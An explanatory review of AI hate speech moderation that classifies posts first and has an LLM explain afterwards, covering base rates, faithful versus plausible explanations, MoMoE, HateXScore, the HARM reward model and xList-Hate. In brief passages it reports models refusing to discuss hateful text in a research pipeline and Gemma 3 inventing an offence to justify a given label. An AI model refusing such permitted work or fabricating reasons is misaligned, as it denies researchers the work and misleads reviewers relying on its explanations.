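# AI hate speech moderation that classifies first and explains afterwards

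## How a moderation system flags a post and then explains the flag

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. Hate speech is, roughly, abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to. It is one of the harder categories to moderate because the same words can attack a group in one post and condemn the attack in another. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so software makes most of the first judgements. This software is usually a classifier, a model that gives a post a label or a score, such as the probability that it is hate speech, without giving reasons.

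Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can follow written instructions, can supply reasons for a flag. In a classify-then-explain design, the classifier decides the label, and then an LLM, the explainer, writes why the post broke the rules. A few reason-first systems, including xList-Hate and Explain the Flag, gather reasons or evidence before the verdict. *Explain the Flag* (2026) presents written reasons as a way to make detection "more transparent, accountable, and informative". Proponents of such systems also argue that reasons earn users' trust and make moderation fairer across groups.

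These hopes combine three questions that need separate answers: whether the decision is right, whether the explanation reports how the system reached it, and whether the explanation helps its reader. A system can do well on any one of them and badly on the others.

### From post to appeal

Suppose someone writes, "A man on my bus called Muslims vermin this morning and nobody said a word." She is condemning what she heard. The classifier gives her post a score of 0.87. The platform's staff have set a threshold of 0.80, so the system flags the post as possibly breaking a rule. The staff can lower the threshold to catch more hate speech, but the system will then flag more harmless posts too.

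The system then passes the post and its label to the explainer, with an instruction such as "explain why this post is hateful". The LLM might reply, "The post compares Muslims to vermin, which dehumanises people because of their religion." This describes the phrase fairly but leaves out that the post's author was quoting someone else.

The next step depends on the platform and often on the score. Some posts go to a human reviewer, who sees the text, the flag and the explanation, and decides what to do. Software removes others, usually those with very high scores, without human review. An explanation shown to a reviewer can change the outcome, for better or worse, but after an automatic removal it can only change what the post's author learns. The author receives a notice and can appeal. European Union law requires the notice to state the platform's reasons. If a reviewer agrees with the author,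 the platform restores the post.

### Hate speech has no single definition

A classifier learns from posts labelled by people whose ideas of what counts as hate speech differ. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) compares official definitions. The Council of Europe's 1997 recommendation covers expression that spreads, incites, promotes or justifies hatred. The United Nations' 2019 working definition also covers language that is merely "pejorative" about people's identity, and the UN adds that no universally agreed legal definition exists.

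Researchers also define hate speech inconsistently. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects two definitions from 2021. One names ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation as typical targets, while the other counts any negative trait ascribed to a group and gives "all poor people are stupid" as its example. Whether a classifier treats an insult to the poor as hate speech therefore depends on which dataset it learned from. Of the 135 datasets that *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) examined, 23 report no definition, 71 borrow an earlier one and 41 state their own. Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025), in *HatePRISM*, compared the rules of 14 countries and 14 platforms with the papers that introduce research datasets. Only 16% of those papers matched countries' regulations, and 8% matched the rules of the platform that supplied the posts. A classifier built on such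 data may enforce a rule that no platform has adopted.

*xList-Hate* (2026) found that international bodies' and platforms' definitions of hate speech all require hostile content aimed at a protected group. It treats quotation, reporting and satire as a separate matter that systems must check to avoid systematic false alarms. The post about the bus is one such case.

A platform that uses an LLM can put its own definition of hate speech in the prompt, in the hope that the model applies it. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this on four hate speech datasets by classifying the same texts with and without each dataset's definition. Supplying the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. Out of 28 comparisons, agreement with the human labels rose significantly in eight and fell significantly in eight. A definition can therefore change many verdicts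 without reliably bringing them closer to human judgments, and an explanation that cites "our hate speech policy" doesn't prove that the policy influenced the verdict.

### Why platforms put a cheap model first

Moderation software has to be cheap to run because it must run on every post, and a platform earns very little from each one. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, adds that moderation is essential but brings in no direct revenue, so the teams that run it rarely get priority for resources.

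Paschalides and colleagues recorded a classification cost of $0.033 per 1,000 texts for Jev, a hosted model that chooses among fixed answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.120 and its GPT-6 Sol $1.177. A platform with 100 million posts a day would pay $3,300 daily for Jev and $117,700 for Sol. Typical waiting times ranged from 48 milliseconds for Laya, a small model on the researchers' own server, to 1,426 milliseconds for Sol. Sol was only slightly more accurate than Jev on these test sentences, scoring 0.976 compared with 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs hateful and harmless texts equally. Laya scored 0.701. These prices cover only the verdict, and each written explanation adds to the cost because the model must generate more text.

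A moderation system can save money by filtering content with a cheap model and sending only the remainder to an expensive one. *LLM Content Moderation at Scale*, a blog post on moderation engineering from tianpan.co, reports that production systems keep 97.5% of content from reaching the large model, which cuts costs to about 1.5% of those of running it on everything. The blog post names no system, but its figures match those in *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a TikTok paper about video moderation.

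TikTok's first stage, the router, compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk "seed" videos and passes on only those that resemble them. This removed 97.5% of the traffic, and a model that handles both images and text judged the rest. The paper reports that the system used 1.5% of the computation of full deployment, which is lower than the 2.5% share of videos that still reach the large model, but does not break the figure down. In a live trial on 12 moderation issues, automatic actions rose by 41% on average and precision, the share of actions that were correct, by 19%. F1, a score that combines precision with the share of violations caught, rose from 36.81 to 61.29. This is a gain of about 24 points, or 66.5%, which the blog misreads as 66.5 points.

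The paper makes a good economic case for two-stage moderation but should not be taken as evidence for more than that. It does not name the 12 issues, so hate speech may not be among them. Its large model outputs only "Yes" or "No", without explanation. At TikTok the expensive model also makes the finer decision, whereas in classify-then-explain the cheap model decides and the expensive one writes the explanation. In both arrangements, a violation that the cheap stage misses is not checked again, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, likewise concludes that efficient models can handle most routine traffic and that the largest may be too slow and costly for real-time use.

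### How often the flag is wrong

Because hate speech is a small share of what people post, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when it catches most hateful posts. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 9,000 hateful posts and 19,800 that are not hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
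| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, is 2%. Its false-negative rate, the share of hateful posts that it misses, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. More than two in three flags are mistakes, despite the 2% false-positive rate, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1.

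In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same classifier would have 83% precision if 10% of posts were hateful, but only about 4% if 0.1% were. This is one reason moderation systems perform better in tests than in use. Roughly 31% of the posts in HateXplain, a standard test dataset, are hate speech. Even there, Paschalides and colleagues found that only 49% of the posts GPT-5.6 Luna flagged as hate speech were hateful, though it caught 94% of the hateful posts. GPT-6 Sol caught 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

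If the explainer is instructed only to say why a flagged post is hateful, it writes 28,800 explanations, and 19,800 of them justify flagging harmless posts. It writes nothing about the 1,000 hateful posts that the classifier missed, because it never receives them.

A designer could let the explainer overturn flags. Suppose it clears 80% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. That leaves 3,960 wrong flags and 8,550 right ones, and precision rises to 68%. The improvement comes entirely from letting the LLM change the label, not from the explanations it writes. The number of hateful posts that stay up also grows from 1,000 to 1,450.

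### Kinds of explanation

The reason given for a label, its rationale, can take several forms. The simplest is a set of marked words. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), an early example, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a network with very little moderation. Three crowd workers judged each post hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average between five and six words in a post of about 23.

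The workers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three chose different labels for 919 posts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a later review of 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the HateXplain label. The two reviewers found 335 of these labels problematic, often because the line between offensive and hateful was unclear. They looked only at posts where the model and the label differed, so labels in the rest of the dataset may well be more reliable.

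Software can mark words as well, for instance by deleting parts of a post and measuring how much the score changes. Mathew and colleagues compared software's marks with the human ones. The most accurate classifier, a version of the language model BERT, reached 70% accuracy but scored only 0.12 for overlap with the human marks, while an older type of network with 63% accuracy scored 0.22. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, have since collected human marks for posts in Hindi and Telugu as well as English. In one Hindi post, the LLMs they tested marked the word for "dogs" but missed two other expressions that the human annotator had marked as offensive. Their own system combines words that affected its classifier with words that an LLM, Llama 3.1, selected separately, so its final marks are only partly evidence of what influenced the classifier.

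A system can also explain a flag by citing a rule. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) built a system in which an LLM applies a short list of numbered rules and cites the one it used. It cited a rule for 99.6% of HateXplain test posts. Someone appealing a flag can do more with a rule number than with a vague notice, but the verdict can still be wrong. During training, the model cited one particular rule for 63 posts and misclassified 33 of them. A related approach splits the definition into questions, such as whether the post is abusive and whether it targets a group, and records each answer. Paschalides and colleagues, who tested this approach, think the answers may help reviewers but should not serve as verified reasons for sanctions.

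When most people talk about an LLM explaining a flag, they mean a free-text explanation, which is flexible and easy to read but hard to check. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes four checks: whether the explanation states a clear conclusion, whether the words it quotes affect the verdict, whether it identifies a protected group, and whether these parts are consistent with each other. Designers can also constrain the format. A structured explanation marks parts of the post and names their role, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison", and a two-sided explanation gives the case for and against the label.

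Finally, some models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a verdict. *Xuanwu* (2026), which describes an industrial moderation model, gives the pattern as "observe first, reason next, conclude finally". This order allows the reasons to influence the label, but whether they did in a given case is a separate question, as it is for every kind of explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

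In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful and the model was wrong.

For the post about the bus, "the post compares Muslims to vermin" is a plausible explanation. Suppose the classifier reacts to the word "Muslims" in almost any negative sentence. The faithful explanation would then be "the score rose because the post mentions Muslims". Readers would recognise that as a terrible reason to remove the post, so the faithful explanation is less convincing, but it is more useful because it exposes the classifier's mistake.

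For marked words there are standard tests of faithfulness, which Mathew and colleagues applied to HateXplain:

comprehensiveness = score of the full post − score without the marked words

sufficiency = score of the full post − score of the marked words alone

If the post scores 0.87, falls to 0.20 once the marked words are removed, and scores 0.85 on the marked words alone, then comprehensiveness is 0.67 and sufficiency is 0.02. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the classifier based its score on the marked words. However, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of a text contributes independently, which is often untrue of language. They recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is instead of classing it as either faithful or unfaithful.

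An explainer that receives only the post and the label cannot tell which words caused the flag. If two classifiers flag the post, one because of "Muslims" and the other because of "vermin", the explainer receives the same input in both cases, so its answer can't depend on which classifier was used. If it names one of the two words as the cause, it will be wrong about one of the classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that plausibility dominates in separate text generators of this kind, and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee".

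A model's explanation of its own decision may still be a good guess. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer to a slightly different question. They compared LLMs' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap to perfect prediction, and the other models' explanations closed 28% to 33%. The advantage was consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The questions covered topics such as medical diagnosis, income and moral dilemmas, so the figures may not carry over to hate speech.

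Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special access to its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that it does, because after training, models explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. It also reports that explainers do better the more they resemble their target, which is a disadvantage for a large LLM that has to explain a small classifier. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-explanation when two models were trained on the same evidence about one model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a system can pass some standard tests of verbal explanation without any access to the target's internals.

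The dispute matters less for moderation than it seems, because even on the sceptical view, an outside model learns to explain another by studying many examples of its behaviour, and a post with its label is only one example. To get faithful explanations, a platform could give its explainer the classifier's scores for edited versions of the post, then check the explanation against those scores.

### What each claim would need

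To support the claim that written reasons show people how the system decides, researchers have to experiment on the classifier. If the explanation gives the comparison with vermin as the reason for the flag, they can replace "vermin" with "heroes" and score the post again. If the score stays at 0.85, the explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures how plausible an explanation seems, so asking readers whether it seems accurate is not enough.

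Trust needs a different sort of evidence, because an increase in trust is not always good. In the example above, 69% of flags are wrong, so an explanation that made people believe every flag would do harm. A useful experiment would measure whether explanations lead people to accept more of the right flags and reject more of the wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that few studies compare explanation methods on false positives and false negatives. Explanations that passed this test could still fail to make the system transparent. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions without learning anything true about how it works.

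Testing the fairness claim requires error rates for each group, because the claim is about who bears the errors. Suppose two groups each write 100,000 harmless posts, and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 2% for the first and 4% for the second. The first group receives 2,000 wrong flags and the second 4,000. Explaining every flag changes neither number. Appeals could reduce both, but if 10% of the wrong flags in each group are reversed, 1,800 and 3,600 remain, and the second group still has twice as many. To get down to 1,800, the second group would need 2,200 reversals, or 55% of its wrong flags.

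Audits that change only the group named in a sentence have measured gaps between groups. Badhe and Tiwari use a related measure, the subgroup false-positive rate. This is how often the model calls a post hate speech when the post mentions a protected group but is not hateful. The group mentioned need not be the one the poster belongs to. Given only a written policy, three current models had rates between 41% and 55% on HateXplain. Those rates come from 137 posts, many of them offensive in other ways, and would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. Adding the learned list of rules changed the verdicts of one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and cut its rate from 41% to 17%. On another dataset, where the model's main fault had been missing coded hate, the same method raised the rate from 7% to 19%, though this was an increase from only two wrong verdicts to five.

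## MoMoE, a system that explains after its classifiers have voted

Reddit hosts more than 125,000 communities, each with its own rules and unpaid moderators. A classifier trained on one community's removals may not suit another, and a new community has no removals to train on. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one system for all of them, a "Mixture of Moderation Experts". Several small language models, the "experts", vote on whether to remove a comment, and a larger model, GPT-4o, then writes a short explanation for the moderator. The system covers every kind of rule violation, including hate speech. It is a good example of classify-then-explain because its designers published the instructions they gave GPT-4o.

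### How the experts learn and vote

One version of MoMoE has seven community experts, each based on a large subreddit such as r/politics, r/science or r/AskHistorians. For each subreddit, Goyal and colleagues took 10,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, with a record of whether moderators had removed each one and the comment it replied to. They fine-tuned small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, on 80% of this data. Each expert is given a comment, the one it replies to and the subreddit's rules, and outputs only "True" (remove) or "False" (keep).

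The other version has five norm-violation experts, which cover incivility, low-effort or off-topic comments, bad-faith arguments, spam and misinformation, and breaches of a forum's rules about how discussions should run. The data did not record which rule each removed comment had broken, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to name the most likely one, even if the comment seemed to break none. Two of the researchers checked 140 of its choices and judged 87% correct. The researchers then sorted the rules into the five themes. "Civility and Respect" combines rules against hateful speech and racism with rules against rudeness and personal attacks, so its expert outputs "True" for both a racist comment and a merely rude one.

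A new comment goes through four steps. The first, Allocate, gives each expert a weight. In one method, a classifier estimates which of the seven subreddits the comment came from, or which of the five themes it belongs to, and its probabilities become the weights. On comments from the original seven subreddits it identified the subreddit 78% of the time and the theme 62% of the time. The other method measures how similar the comment is, on average, to the comments in each expert's field. If *s*ᵢ is the average similarity for expert *i*, the expert's weight is

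*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / 0.1).

An expert whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's therefore gets about 1.65 times the weight.

In the second step, Predict, the experts vote on whether to remove the comment. The third, Aggregate, keeps the votes of the *K* experts with the highest weights, where the designers choose *K*. It can then add up the weights of the experts that voted for removal and remove the comment if the total exceeds 0.5. Or it can use a simple majority instead. The last step, Explain, sends a record of the earlier steps to GPT-4o.

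### One comment through the four steps

Goyal and colleagues print MoMoE's output for a comment that contained "go back to your country" and "lmao". The Civility and Respect expert had the most weight, at 0.35. The output lists the level of agreement as two out of five experts and the system's confidence as 0.58. The table shows one set of weights and votes that fits these figures. Of those weights and votes, only the 0.35 is from the paper.

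| Expert | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Civility and respect | 0.35 | Remove |
| Low effort or off topic | 0.23 | Remove |
| Bad-faith arguments | 0.20 | Keep |
| Rules on running discussions | 0.14 | Keep |
| Spam and misinformation | 0.08 | Keep |

The two votes for removal carry a total weight of 0.58, so the system removes the comment under the weighted rule. The comment would stay up under simple majority, by three votes to two.

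GPT-4o then receives the experts' votes and confidence levels, along with three sample explanations to imitate. It also needs the comment, because its instructions ask for up to three passages that "likely led to the moderation outcome". It must write a summary of at most 25 words, two short points about the top expert and the level of agreement, and a "trace" with the decision, the confidence and the passages.

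For this comment, the summary reads "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus", and the trace gives the decision as "REMOVE". These help a moderator by showing that the system leans towards removal but its experts were divided. However, none of the five experts specialises in hate speech. The votes can show that the civility expert objected, but GPT-4o had to infer that the objection was to hate speech rather than, say, rudeness.

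### Results on 30 unseen communities

The main test used comments from 30 subreddits not used in training, including r/personalfinance and r/depression. The best version with community experts reached a micro-F1 (the F1 score over all comments together) of 0.72, and the best version with norm-violation experts reached 0.67. The strongest baseline, a single Mistral model fine-tuned on all seven communities, scored 0.656. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.565 and GPT-4o scored 0.521. Detoxify, an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, scored 0.38.

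These scores are less impressive than they look. The test set had as many removed comments as kept ones, so a program that removed every comment would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall (the share of violations caught) of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. That equals the best score of the norm-violation experts. The program would score this high because F1 does not count harmless comments correctly left alone.

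Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that both versions flag too many comments. With Llama models and similarity-based weights, the community experts had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.73. On a balanced test, that means they flagged roughly 43% of the comments that moderators had left up. The same calculation gives about 71% for the norm-violation experts. Researchers have previously estimated that only 6% to 7% of comments on Reddit break a community's norms. At that rate, only about 11% of the community experts' flags would be right. For the norm-violation experts, it would be about 7%, which is hardly better than picking comments at random.

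A different threshold could help. When the researchers cut the share of violations to 5% in data from two subreddits, the best version still ranked a violating comment above a harmless one 90% of the time in r/Overwatch, but only 71% of the time in r/hillaryclinton. The researchers recommend the norm-violation version for sorting comments that a human will check, not for automatic removal. For all these figures, they treated the moderators' past decisions as correct, including any that were biased or careless.

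### How much of the decision the explanation covers

To test the explanations, Goyal and colleagues read 120 of them, four from each subreddit, and compared them with the record of the votes. All 120 matched. Reddit's moderators did not take part, and the researchers list the lack of a user study as a limitation. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o copies and condenses the record accurately, which matters because a language model could easily have garbled the numbers.

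Whether such a summary is faithful depends on which part of the decision it describes. It can be entirely faithful to the Aggregate step. For example, a statement that two experts with a combined weight of 0.58 outvoted the rest can describe exactly how the comment was removed. A moderator could also use these summaries to find faults, such as the spam expert repeatedly deciding cases about racism.

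MoMoE does not explain the individual votes. Each comes from a language model with billions of parameters that outputs one word. Under the weighted rule, the classifier's weights often give a single expert more than half the total, so that expert decides alone. This happened in 72.7% of cases with the community experts and 69.3% with the norm-violation experts. In those cases, "the civility expert voted to remove it" is accurate but gives little more information than "the classifier flagged it".

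The passages that GPT-4o picks out are a bigger problem, because MoMoE does not record which words influenced an expert. GPT-4o reads the comment and guesses. Its guess appears in the trace beside the decision and the confidence, which come from the system's own record, and a moderator cannot tell which parts are recorded and which are guessed. The check of 120 explanations could not have caught a wrong guess, because the record of the votes contains no passages to compare it with.

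If all seven community experts vote and the majority wins, the weights have no effect on the result. An explanation that names the "top expert" and its weight can then mislead readers into thinking the weight mattered.

### Scoring explanations automatically

A platform that produces thousands of explanations a day can't check them by hand, so researchers have looked for automatic scores. Even the usual scores for marked words, which measure overlap with the words humans marked, can disagree. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), two standard overlap measures had a correlation of only 0.01. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that such scores may not suit free-text explanations, which have no reference answer.

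HateXScore, Hu and Lee's set of four checks, needs no reference answer. It scores each explanation between 0 and 1 on each check and averages the scores. One of their examples is a post that condemns the Klan and jokes that "calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam". The explanation quotes "white trash", calls it a slur against White people and concludes that the text is hateful. Hu and Lee first changed the quotation to "white bubble", which is not in the post, then restored it and removed the mention of White people.

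| Check | Condition for a "hateful" verdict | Original | False quotation | No group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | States that the text is hateful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotation | Quotes words that affect the verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target group | Links a protected group to the hateful content | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | Quotation scores at least 0.3 and target group scores 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
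| Average | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the quotation check experiments on the model. The software masks the quoted words, reruns the model on the post, and scores the quotation by how much the predicted probability of hate changes. This applies the comprehensiveness test for marked words to quotations. A quotation that covers the whole post scores 0, because masking everything would prove nothing. The default list of protected groups comes from the United Nations, but a platform can substitute its own.

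Because the consistency check depends on two of the other checks, one fault can lower the total twice. An explanation with a quotation score of 0.30 and full marks elsewhere gets 0.825. If the quotation score drops to 0.29, the consistency check fails too and the total falls to about 0.57. The printed formula is also flawed for "not hateful" verdicts. It allows them at most 0.75, because an explanation that names a group automatically fails the consistency check. Hu and Lee report averages too high for this rule, so their software probably treats these verdicts differently.

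HateXScore distinguishes between models with similar accuracy. On HateXplain posts, Mistral-7B was slightly more accurate than LLaMA-8B (67% versus 63.5%), but its explanations scored lower, averaging 0.583 to LLaMA's 0.827. Most of that gap comes from the quotation and consistency checks. Mistral often quoted words that made little difference to its verdict.

Three annotators with experience in hate speech moderation rated 600 of GPT-4o's explanations so that the scores could be compared with human judgement. Agreement among them, where 1 is perfect, was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for target groups. Adding HateXScore as a fourth rater gave 0.783 and 0.746, so its scores matched the annotators' ratings about as closely as those ratings matched one another.

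This is good evidence for the target-group check, which a person can judge by reading, but weaker evidence for the quotation check. The annotators had to say whether the quoted words influenced the verdict, but they saw only the post, the verdict and the explanation. They could judge whether the words were a plausible reason for the verdict, but not whether the model had used them.

An explanation can score highly even if its verdict is wrong, and Hu and Lee don't intend the score to measure whether the verdict is right. The dataset labels the post about the Klan as not hateful, yet an explanation that calls it hateful scores a perfect 1.0. An explanation that accused the woman on the bus of comparing Muslims to vermin could score just as well, because it would state a conclusion, quote a word that probably matters and name a protected group. None of the four checks tests whether the post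 is condemning what it quotes.

The consistency check is also shallow, since it compares scores without examining the argument. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2026) examines the argument by asking models how their separate reasons support their conclusion. The three Llama models and one Ministral model it tested wrote plausible explanations at first, but gave inconsistent or irrelevant answers to these questions.

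### Why standard scores penalise naming the stereotype

Another option is to have a model grade the explanations. Developers already use reward models, which score a text's quality, to train language models to give answers people prefer. But many reward models have learned to favour safe, inoffensive language, while a good explanation of hate speech may have to spell out an ugly stereotype.

Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, built a dataset called SBIC-Explain to measure the problem. They started with 30,899 posts for which human annotators had already recorded whether the post was offensive, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. Four language models explained each post three times, first from the post alone, then with the annotators' judgment of whether it was offensive, and finally with the target group and stereotype as well. This produced 370,788 explanations.

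In the second condition, the model receives a label without the reasons for it, as in classify-then-explain moderation. One post jokes about painting a computer black to make it run faster, only for it to stop working. Given the post alone, Google's Gemma 3 described it as a harmless joke by someone who did not understand computers. When told that the post was offensive, it made up an offence, that the joke might belittle people with technical knowledge. It explained that the joke was about Black people only when it was given the stereotype.

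Vecchi and colleagues asked crowd workers to rank the three explanations for 200 posts and discarded 257 of the 600 responses as careless or inconsistent. For offensive posts, readers preferred the explanation written with the label to the one written without it only 48% of the time, so the label alone did not help. Over all posts, they preferred the explanation written with the stereotype to the one written from the post alone 61% of the time, a real but modest preference. Only 23% of rankings followed the full expected order, compared with 17% by chance.

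The next table compares these preferences with those of ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, and HARM, the researchers' replacement for it. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the explanation with more information was preferred. The last row covers offensive posts only.

| Comparison | Readers | ArmoRM | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label over post alone | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| Stereotype over post alone | 61% | 49% | 87% |
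| Stereotype over label | 59% | 28% | 79% |

ArmoRM nearly reverses the readers' preference in the last row. A second reward model, URM, did even worse there, at 23%. Language models that graded the explanations from 1 to 5 scored the richer one higher only 11% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted every tie as an error.

To test whether the wording was to blame, the researchers rewrote some explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes. ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average. In one case, the original said a joke portrayed Ethiopians as "thin starving", while the rewritten version referred only to "stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance". The vaguer explanation scored 56% higher. A company that trained its explainer with such a reward model would probably get explanations that avoid saying what was wrong with the post.

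HARM, the Hate-Aware Reward Model, is a small addition to ArmoRM, which rates a text on 19 qualities such as coherence, truthfulness and safety. HARM keeps those ratings but learns new weights for them, with one set for explanations of offensive posts and another for the rest. It has only 841 adjustable numbers. During training it sees pairs of explanations and learns to score the one written with more information higher. If *R* is HARM's score, the probability that explanation A is better than explanation B is

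*P*(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%.

HARM's results look excellent on a test that rewards it for reproducing the order it learned in training. Readers agreed with that order in only about six comparisons out of ten. HARM favours the stereotype over the post alone 87% of the time, which makes it more consistent than the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent. Vecchi and colleagues describe the order as a noisy tendency and say HARM should not decide what counts as offensive.

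An explanation that names a stereotype can also be wrong. In one post, a Hmong American describes asking a postal clerk for Pixar stamps and being pressed to buy Chinese New Year stamps instead. The explanation written with the stereotype says the post perpetuates stereotypes about Asian people, but its author was the one being stereotyped. HARM's training rule ranks explanations like this above ones that name no stereotype, because it treats the label as correct.

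### Testing the classifier behind the label

HateXScore's quotation test repeats the question to the LLM that wrote the explanation. This makes sense in Hu and Lee's experiments, where one model gives both the verdict and the reasons. In classify-then-explain, a different model makes the decision, so the test would measure what influences the explainer. SBIC-Explain contains no classifier, since its labels come from people. When Vecchi and colleagues asked readers which explanation was most "faithful", they meant faithful to the post. If a platform replaced its classifier with one that flags the same posts for different reasons, neither the quotation test score nor the readers' ratings would change.

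However, the quotation test is easy to adapt. For MoMoE, it would mean masking "go back to your country" and running the experts again. If the civility expert still voted to remove the comment, the phrase was not necessary for its vote, and the explanation should not single it out as the cause. This would take one extra run per expert for each passage.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (2026) applied this kind of test to classifiers. Deleting the words that an explanation had identified hurt the classifiers' performance more than deleting words at random, so the explanations had identified words that affected the classifiers' decisions. Explanations from SHAP and LIME were the most faithful, ahead of those from LLMs and words chosen by hand, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers selected the words. SHAP and LIME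 estimate each word's influence by altering the text and recording how the classifier's output changes. They have an obvious advantage in such a test because they query the classifier before explaining it, which MoMoE's explainer never does.

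## xList-Hate and Explain the Flag, which gather reasons before the verdict

Unlike MoMoE, a reason-first system collects findings about a post and derives the verdict from them, so its explanation can report findings that were used in the decision. How much this helps depends on where the findings come from and whether they improve the verdict.

### Ten questions and a decision tree

In *xList-Hate*, a language model answers ten narrow questions about a post instead of classifying it as hate speech or not. Researchers at the Technical University of Madrid drew the questions from the hate speech definitions of five organisations, including the United Nations, and five large platforms.

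| No. | Topic | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protected target | Does the post target anyone because of a characteristic such as race, religion or disability? |
| 2 | Derogatory content | Does it insult them or show contempt because of that characteristic? |
| 3 | Slurs and stereotypes | Does it use an explicit slur, epithet or negative stereotype? |
| 4 | Dehumanisation | Does it compare a group to something less than human, or demonise it as a threat? |
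| 5 | Scapegoating | Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing because of its identity? |
| 6 | Exclusion | Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights? |
| 7 | Threats | Does it threaten a group or wish it harm? |
| 8 | Incitement | Does it call on others to attack a group? |
| 9 | Endorsement | Is the author serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking? |
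| 10 | Likely effect | Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity? |

The LLM receives each question in a separate call, without its answers to the other questions. Each call includes a note on the question's scope and a few worked examples. The LLM writes a short reason and then "Yes" or "No". Some models refuse to discuss hateful text or ignore the required format. In those cases the software records whichever of "Yes" or "No" has the higher probability under the model, so the text beside the answer may be a refusal rather than a reason.

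Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A decision tree, a flow chart that a program learns from labelled posts, turns the pattern into a verdict by checking one answer at a time. The researchers show a tree trained on answers that a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters gave about posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments. One comment, "I learned that women ain't shit", passes through the tree in five steps.

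| Step | Question | Answer | The LLM's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slurs and stereotypes (3) | Yes | The phrase is an epithet |
| 2 | Endorsement (9) | Yes | The author is stating a personal belief |
| 3 | Threats (7) | No | There is no threat |
| 4 | Dehumanisation (4) | Yes | The phrase is dehumanising |
| 5 | Scapegoating (5) | No | It calls women worthless but does not blame them for social problems |

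The verdict is "hateful" because annotators had given that label to 60% of the training comments that reached this point. The other five answers play no part. The percentage only reflects how annotators labelled similar training comments, so it doesn't measure how bad this comment is. Another comment followed the same path as far as the scapegoating question, but received a "Yes" there and another for exclusion, and still finished slightly lower, at 57%.

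The endorsement question matters most for the woman on the bus. If the LLM recognises that she is quoting someone, it should answer "No" and send her post down a different branch. Her post could still be removed. The researchers' example of a quotation is a song lyric with slurs and a wish for harm. The LLM correctly answered that the author was not endorsing it, but the tree cleared it by only 51% to 49%. The researchers present this as a success for the endorsement question, though a slightly different training set could have reversed the verdict.

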